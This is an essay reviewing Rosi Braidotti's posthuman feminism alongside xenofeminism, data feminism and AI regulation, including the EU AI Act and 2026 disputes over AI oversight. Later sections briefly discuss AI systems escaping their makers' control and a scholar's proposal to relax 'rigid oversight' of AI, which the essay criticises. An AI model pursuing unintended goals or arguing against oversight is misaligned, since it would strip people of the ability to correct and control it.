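In 2015 an international collective called Laboria Cuboniks published *Xenofeminism: A Politics for Alienation*. Its name is an anagram of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a largely French group of mathematicians. *Xenofeminist Hope and Dread or How to Move Beyond Patriarchal Technocapitalism* explains that the group prized abstraction and rigour. Helen Hester, a member of the collective, calls xenofeminism "technomaterialist, anti-naturalist, and gender abolitionist", as quoted in the blogger aly's *Xenofeminism: Immanence or Transcendence?* (2020). Xenofeminists want to use medicine and software to end gender as a system that distributes power. The text printed in Glass Bead's *Xenofeminism* calls for "a feminism at ease with computation" that goes beyond defending women from online harassment and pursues "freedom-to".

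Braidotti probably engages little with the Xenofeminists in the book, though this is uncertain. Polity's early description, from when it planned a 120-page book for October 2020, named "the Xenofeminists" first among the activists continuing the feminist struggle. The later description on Braidotti's website mentions only "a new generation of feminist activists". The Xenofeminists have no heading in the contents, and neither Shildrick nor Rodriguez-Muguruza mentions them.

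Xenofeminism is close to Braidotti's position. *Sapience + Care* reads the xenofeminist manifesto as a call for the posthuman and uses Braidotti's phrase "a non-dualistic understanding of nature–culture interaction" to explain why. But it also finds that the manifesto draws heavily on humanism, especially in its reliance on reason, justice and emancipation. Braidotti distrusts this language because the Man of Reason used his supposed rationality to justify ruling others. Her history is sound and counts against the men who claimed to own reason, but the xenofeminists have the better argument on this point because that history does not show that feminists should leave reason to those men.

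In *Xenofeminism*, Laboria Cuboniks propose a "universalist politics assembled from the needs of every human". Their universalism is less naive than the word suggests, because they treat it as something people have yet to assemble. Braidotti says much the same of her "we", but she would object to "every human", which leaves out all other species.

The deeper disagreement is about nature. The manifesto ends with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!", which is persuasive when applied to a dangerous pregnancy but much less persuasive as environmental policy. *Appropriating the Alien*, a critique of the movement, connects this confidence with accelerationism, a left-wing programme for pushing technology past the limits capitalism sets on it, and finds faith in technology and scorn for local politics in both. Braidotti could not share that scorn, because she starts from particular bodies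 in particular places. Her zoe/geo/techno formula also gives her a reply to the slogan, which is that people who change nature are part of what they are changing, and that reproductive technology depends on someone supplying the eggs.

### Data feminism

Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein published *Data Feminism* in 2020. Braidotti's book has no heading on data feminism either. D'Ignazio and Klein wanted guidelines that people who work with data could apply, or could use to justify refusing to work with it. Their seven principles are to examine power, challenge power, rethink binaries and hierarchies, value emotion and embodiment as sources of knowledge, consider the context of data, embrace pluralism and make labour visible. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restates all seven for artificial intelligence and proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent.

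Their examples are more specific than Braidotti's. Landlords in the United States buy automated scores that rate tenants from eviction records, arrest records and credit histories, but tenants have no comparable way to learn how often a landlord evicts people unfairly. Examining power here means noticing who has the information, and challenging it might mean building the tool that tenants lack. Drivers for ride-hailing companies have done something similar by pooling their data through the Worker Info Exchange to investigate their employers.

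D'Ignazio also helped activists across the Americas build a classifier, a program that sorts texts, to find news reports of women and girls killed because of their gender. The activists did not want full automation because they doubted that any one definition would fit every case, and they saw reading about each death as a way of honouring the woman. The finished tool therefore helps them search but leaves the reading to them. Human rights groups in many countries now use it. The project combined pluralism with attention to emotion, and the designers made better software than they would have alone.

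Braidotti reached some of these ideas earlier. Her discussion of offshore cyborgs makes labour visible, and the principle on emotion and embodiment draws on Haraway's situated knowledge, as Braidotti does. But she does not explain how to put her ideas into practice. A team can apply the seventh principle by finding out who labelled its data and what they earned, whereas it would have to work out for itself how to apply zoe/geo/techno. Hoogeveen (2024), reviewing the book in the journal *Lectora*, values its history of technofeminism but finds that it sometimes offers mapping instead of detailed argument about what posthuman feminism can do. Principles, however, can be applied superficially, as when a company consults a few users and announces that it has embraced pluralism. Klein and D'Ignazio concede this, and warn that participation can be a token gesture or come too late to alter a design.

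Klein and D'Ignazio also differ from Braidotti philosophically. They appeal to a "shared humanity" and to "emphatically human" models of care and solidarity to resist the corporate takeover of AI. Braidotti wants feminists to outgrow this humanist vocabulary, but it does not seem to have hampered them. Their proposed environmental principle brings them closer to her concern for the planet by another route.

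### An illustration: a database with two sexes

Suppose a health service records every patient in its database as male or female and invites only those recorded as female to cervical screening. A trans man recorded as male gets no invitation, although he may still have a cervix. A non-binary patient has to choose an answer they consider false.

A cyberfeminist in the style of VNS Matrix would mock the form, perhaps by submitting hundreds of invented sexes and exhibiting the error messages in a gallery. This would show the public a rule that most people never notice. But the trans man would still be waiting for his letter unless somebody used the embarrassment to demand a repair, which is roughly the condition Braidotti set for parody.

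A xenofeminist would redesign the system. She could replace the single entry with the facts medicine needs, such as which organs a patient has and which hormones they take, and offer the new software to every hospital. The letter would then arrive, and gender would have one fewer administrative use. The danger is that a few technically skilled people would decide for everyone which facts about a body matter.

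A data feminist would start by asking patients how the record had affected them and who else could see it. D'Ignazio and Klein describe a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are also the most endangered by it. A record that identifies trans patients can get them the right care, but a hostile government can use it to find them. A data feminist might therefore let patients decide what the service stores and who may read it, which would take longer than installing new software and would leave gender itself in place.

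Braidotti's 1996 essay also suggests caution about deleting the entry for sex altogether. She argued that men and women are not in symmetrical positions, and that talk of a world beyond gender can hide a gap that is still growing. A hospital that stopped recording sex would lose its easiest way of finding out whether women wait longer than men for pain relief.

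## Gender, race and power in AI and digital culture

Braidotti pays far more attention to who owns a technology than to how it works. A hospital and a data broker, for example, could use the same patient database for very different purposes. In *Posthuman Feminism* she analyses the economy behind digital technology, and in later work she applies that analysis to AI.

### Who gains and who pays

Braidotti's account of digital power starts with how companies make money under advanced capitalism, which she also calls cognitive capitalism. A firm that sells DNA ancestry tests, for example, profits from both data and living matter, because it charges customers for their results and can then charge a drug company for access to their genetic data. In *Transversal Posthumanities* (2019), Braidotti also finds the profit motive in academic research, and contrasts "profit-oriented" work with community-run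 non-profit projects.

In the introduction to *Posthuman Feminism*, Braidotti says that capitalism keeps old inequalities going while creating new ones, and that it also distributes access to technology unequally. The gains from technology therefore go mostly to people who were already advantaged. She expects women, LGBTQ+ people, people of colour and the poor to miss out most often.

In Braidotti's account, the same people also bear more of the harm, while others profit. She describes the people harmed as "excessively exposed" to climate change and pandemics, and quotes Greta Thunberg's remark that those who did least to cause the climate crisis will suffer most from it.

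Braidotti uses COVID-19 as an example and lists women among the groups that lost a disproportionate number of lives, but in most countries men died at higher rates. In Britain and the United States, poor people and several ethnic minorities did die at higher rates, so her example holds better for class and race than for gender.

Very little of *Posthuman Feminism* concerns particular digital systems, and readers who want to know what Braidotti thinks about AI have to look elsewhere. Her introduction mentions robotics once, in a list of fields that are redefining the human, and automation once, as a cause of excitement. It does not mention algorithms or surveillance. None of these four topics has a heading in the book, and Rodriguez-Muguruza summarises every chapter without mentioning any of them.

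### Robots as allies and enemies

Braidotti says more about robots in The Good Robot's *Rosi Braidotti on the Posthuman (Part 1!)* (2021), a podcast interview with Eleanor Drage that came out shortly before the book. Drage asks whether good technology is possible. "Of course it's possible", Braidotti answers, but "some negotiations are necessary", because people who have had to fight to count as human can reasonably see a robot as both an ally and a threat. It doesn't count as human either, so it could be an ally, as it is in some feminist and Afrofuturist fiction. But it is also a tool of advanced capitalism that threatens their jobs. Braidotti traces the left's suspicion of machines to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed them in the 1810s, and thinks feminists are now correcting that suspicion.

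Braidotti contrasts the present with the early twentieth century, when people imagined machines as women, both attractive and threatening. She cites *Metropolis*, the 1927 film in which a robot made to look like a woman called Maria incites workers to revolt. She believes that period is over, because we now have devices in our ears and before our eyes, and nobody can say exactly where the person ends. Technology even makes gender less fixed, since people can use it to alter their bodies and live outside the two standard categories. The break is less complete than she suggests, since Apple and Amazon launched Siri and Alexa in the United States as obedient assistants with women's voices.

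Braidotti argues that the two gender categories survive because splitting humanity in two makes it "really governable", so the economy that multiplies genders also keeps restoring the old pair. To illustrate this, she predicts that planners will send a man and a woman to found the first colony on the Moon, which she expected by 2026. No such colony exists, and a prediction about its crew would not be evidence for her argument. A health service that accepts only "male" or "female" on its forms would have been a better example.

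She also objects to Elon Musk's plans for Mars because she sees in them a "logic of sacrifice" that gives up on a depleted Earth and looks for minerals elsewhere. She wrongly attributes to President Trump a new international law that permits mining in space. The law is an American statute that President Obama signed in 2015, and Trump supported it with an executive order in 2020. If anything, the correction helps her argument, because it suggests that the policy does not depend on one president.

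Drage asks what happens to human autonomy when customer service agents work alongside chatbots. Braidotti replies that people can be morally responsible without being self-sufficient individuals, and draws on Leibniz, Spinoza and Indigenous philosophies that put relations first. She does not return to the customer service agents. If a chatbot drafts bad advice and an agent sends it, somebody has to decide whether the agent, her employer or the software company should be held responsible, and a theory of relations does not make that decision easier.

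### "Posthuman Ethics for AI"

Braidotti finally wrote about AI directly in *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), a five-page article in the *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry*. She calls AI's effect on liberal democracy the crucial issue of our times. She argues that a few platform companies have built "surveillance" societies on a centralised, unchecked business model, and that the newly elected President Trump's alliance with the owners of the technology industry, "Elon Musk first and foremost", makes the problem more urgent.

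The article's most original idea is what Braidotti calls corporate "pan-humanism", in which companies speak of one humanity that AI will both threaten and improve. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits "all of humanity". Braidotti objects that this language hides differences in power between people, and that the interests of "humanity" turn out to match those of the market. She writes that a general appeal to defend humanity "does not cut it for me". As a feminist and a member of the LGBTQ+ community, she wants to know whom the companies will enhance, how, and for what purpose.

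She makes a similar argument about data, saying that AI systems favour results that match dominant cultural norms and treat whatever differs as "error" or "noise". She credits this to "recent scholarship" without naming any. For example, if 95 per cent of the faces in a test set are light-skinned, a program can fail on every other face and still score 95 per cent. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found something close to this in *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

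Braidotti also worries about border control, drone strikes and automated weapons, where a program may help decide who counts as a "suspect". These uses complicate her complaint about exclusion. If developers collect more pictures of the people their program misreads, those people will face fewer false accusations but will also be easier to track. A migrant may lose her chance to cross a border because she was included in the data and the system now recognises her face. For such uses, the better question is whether the state should have the system at all, which collecting more diverse data does not settle.

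Braidotti proposes regulation and alternative technology. She asks for "participation, inclusion, consultation, and regulation" and suggests rules "along the lines proposed by the European Commission", though she does not say which ones. The European Union's AI Act was already a year old by then. She also wants new infrastructure with open access, decentralised networks and community-run projects. Her models are the artists and hackers who, since the 1990s, have used companies' technology against its owners.

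The second remedy is harder with AI than it was with websites. VNS Matrix needed little more than a computer and a connection, whereas training a leading AI model takes a data centre. A community group can adapt a model that a company has released for free, but the company still decides whether to release the next one. Public money for computing would help, as would a legal duty to share models, but both would again depend on the state.

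Much of the article repeats Braidotti's earlier claims that "we" are in this together but are not one and the same, that nobody is "just human", and that transhumanists neglect the Earth and the poor. Several passages, including the one about the left's difficulty with robots, follow the podcast almost word for word. The new material is her criticism of pan-humanism, her attention to data sets and borders, and her appeal to a regulator.

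### What she means by "existential threats"

Braidotti uses the phrase "existential threats" twice in the article and never defines it. The threat comes first from the platforms' business model and later from the "transhumanist project of the tech billionaires", which she links to "techno-feudalism", the idea that platform owners are becoming lords on whom everyone else depends. In both cases she locates the danger in ownership, and people stand to lose democratic control over their future. According to the show notes of Extrapolate with Rob Hof, an undated podcast, she thinks technology oligarchs want to replace democracy with "hierarchical, enslaved societies", and she tells young people that the "doomsday" narrative is fake.

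Researchers on AI risk usually use "existential risk" in a different sense. Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Many of these researchers worry about an AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and that they can no longer stop.

The two dangers can exist separately. If a democratic cooperative took over the most powerful AI system in the world, most of what Braidotti fears would disappear, but any risk of the system escaping control would remain unchanged. If a billionaire instead owned a system that obeyed every order perfectly, engineers would have solved the control problem, but the danger that concerns Braidotti would be at its worst.

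The remedies for concentrated power and for loss of control over AI also differ, and can conflict. Breaking up monopolies and spreading AI among many small groups reduces any one owner's power but gives inspectors more systems to watch. But concentrated ownership can also make a loss of control more likely, because a few companies racing for the same market have a motive to skip safety tests. A permanent dictatorship would even meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, though Braidotti does not argue that the platforms' power is permanent, and her faith in resistance implies that it is not.

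Braidotti comes closest to the problem of controlling AI in The Good Robot interview, when she discusses *Novacene*, a late book by the scientist James Lovelock about intelligent machines that outpace us. She sums up its message as "may they be kind to us", calls it partly science fiction, and complains that it leaves out the environment and the people whom such a future would exclude. The first complaint is odd, because Lovelock argues that the machines would need a cool planet and so would have a reason to help look after it. The second is a fair point about who gets to plan the future, but it doesn't justify setting the danger aside, because machines that nobody could stop would harm the excluded as well.

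### The alliance in September 2026

Braidotti's claim about an alliance was doubtful when she published it in August 2025, because Trump and Musk had quarrelled publicly two months earlier. Two events in September 2026 test the claim better than Trump and Musk's friendship does.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep treating the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company had wanted assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models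 was a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed four days after the appeals ruling. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump, as another law firm, Arnold & Porter, describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX are among the six.

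The accord fits Braidotti's picture fairly well. A president and a handful of companies settled the terms, and their voluntary promises fall far short of the regulation she asks for, although outside auditors are better than none. The ruling does not fit, because if technology owners were becoming feudal lords, a company should have been able to refuse to let the government use its product for surveillance. Instead, the government punished the company and the court let the punishment stand. "Alliance" is therefore too simple a word for a relationship in which the government can favour a company and penalise it in the same week. Braidotti's underlying worry still applies, because the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and the people most likely to be subjected to them had no part in the negotiations.

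### Who is the human in "human-centric"?

In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the Czech legal scholar Krištofík (2026) argues that the European regulation Braidotti recommends is open to her own objections. Article 1 of the AI Act promotes "human-centric" AI but does not define the term. Krištofík finds the fullest definition in the guidelines of an expert group that advised the European Commission. The guidelines give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status" and mention other living things only as part of the "human ecosystem".

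He faults this approach for treating humans and machines as separate and opposed, when people now think and work through their machines. He also concludes that the human the lawmakers had in mind is humanism's "Man", an independent individual who owns property and has a job to lose. In the debate on autonomous weapons, for example, "meaningful human control" refers to the person at the controls and leaves out the people who live under the drones. He cites a single page of *Posthuman Feminism* for the figure of "Man" and relies more on Braidotti's earlier books.

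As an alternative, Krištofík combines Braidotti's ideas with those of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the expert group and later called its human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". In Floridi's information ethics, everything that exists is a bundle of information and has some value for that reason alone. Krištofík calls the result "ontocentric", meaning centred on everything that exists, not only humans. He wants regulators to reinterpret the Act accordingly and gradually redesign it, without giving up dignity or fundamental rights.

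If a program ranks patients in an emergency department, Article 14 requires human oversight, which a hospital might arrange by having a nurse approve each ranking. Krištofík doubts that one person can meaningfully check an opaque system. His regulator would spread the task by requiring disclosure from the developer, continuous monitoring, and enough understanding among everyone involved to hold the system to account. The program would have to be explained to patients as well as the nurse, so that patients could take part in decisions about how the hospital uses it. The regulator would also examine the program's environmental impact from the outset and ask which patients the designers had treated as typical.

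These measures are sensible, but they hardly need Floridi's metaphysics. The Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and an ordinary humanist could ask for the rest on the grounds that patients deserve it. The metaphysics may even make patients harder to protect, because if the patient and the program both have inherent value and neither ranks above the other, the regulator needs another reason to put the patient first. The human-centric approach provides one, and it gives a wronged patient rights she can enforce in court. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* therefore treats the Act as a potential model for AI that preserves rights, but expects it to be difficult to put into practice.

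Krištofík's conclusion raises a bigger problem. He rejects the assumption that humans must always control AI, and hopes that regulators will let it work within a network of relationships, "not subjecting it to a rigid oversight", which he thinks could foster innovation. Technology companies could use this argument to lobby against oversight. Braidotti wants more public control over these companies, and her idea that people and machines are intertwined does not justify inspecting the machines less.

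### A warning to posthumanists

Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025), in *Humanism strikes back?*, warn fellow scholars about this kind of mistake. They observe that posthumanists seem to have welcomed AI because it unsettles humanist ideas, for example by doing things once considered uniquely human. They distinguish "post-dualist self-development" from "technical self-development". The first term appears to refer to the way a self grows through its ties to other beings, with no sharp line between mind and body or human and non-human. The second covers technical development that humans do not supervise, which they insist differs in kind from the other ways matter acts.

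Posthumanists tend to list non-humans together, but the differences between them matter. In the 2025 article, Braidotti says that people are always intermingled with bacteria, animals and plants, and she extends this to algorithms and AI platforms. A gut bacterium and a chatbot both affect the person who depends on them. But companies design chatbots to sound human and make money when people confide in them, and chatbots, unlike bacteria, can write improved versions of their own code.

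Cadman and colleagues argue that posthumanists who overlook this may end up promoting technologies that strengthen humanism and human supremacy. Chatbots are trained on human writing, given a human manner and sold as a way for people to get more done. Someone who welcomes a chatbot as a non-human rival to "Man" may therefore be helping to sell a flattering copy of that old ideal. Carrigan, in *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim*, similarly fears that arguments for taking non-humans seriously could help to make language models legal persons. Krištofík explicitly leaves legal personhood out of his proposal.

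The warning applies less to Braidotti than to Krištofík. She has never treated AI as an innocent newcomer, and in criticising corporate pan-humanism she herself warns that humanism is returning through technology. But she has no equivalent of "technical self-development", and her theory needs one. A regulator has to treat a program that can change itself without supervision differently from one that cannot, even if the same company owns both.
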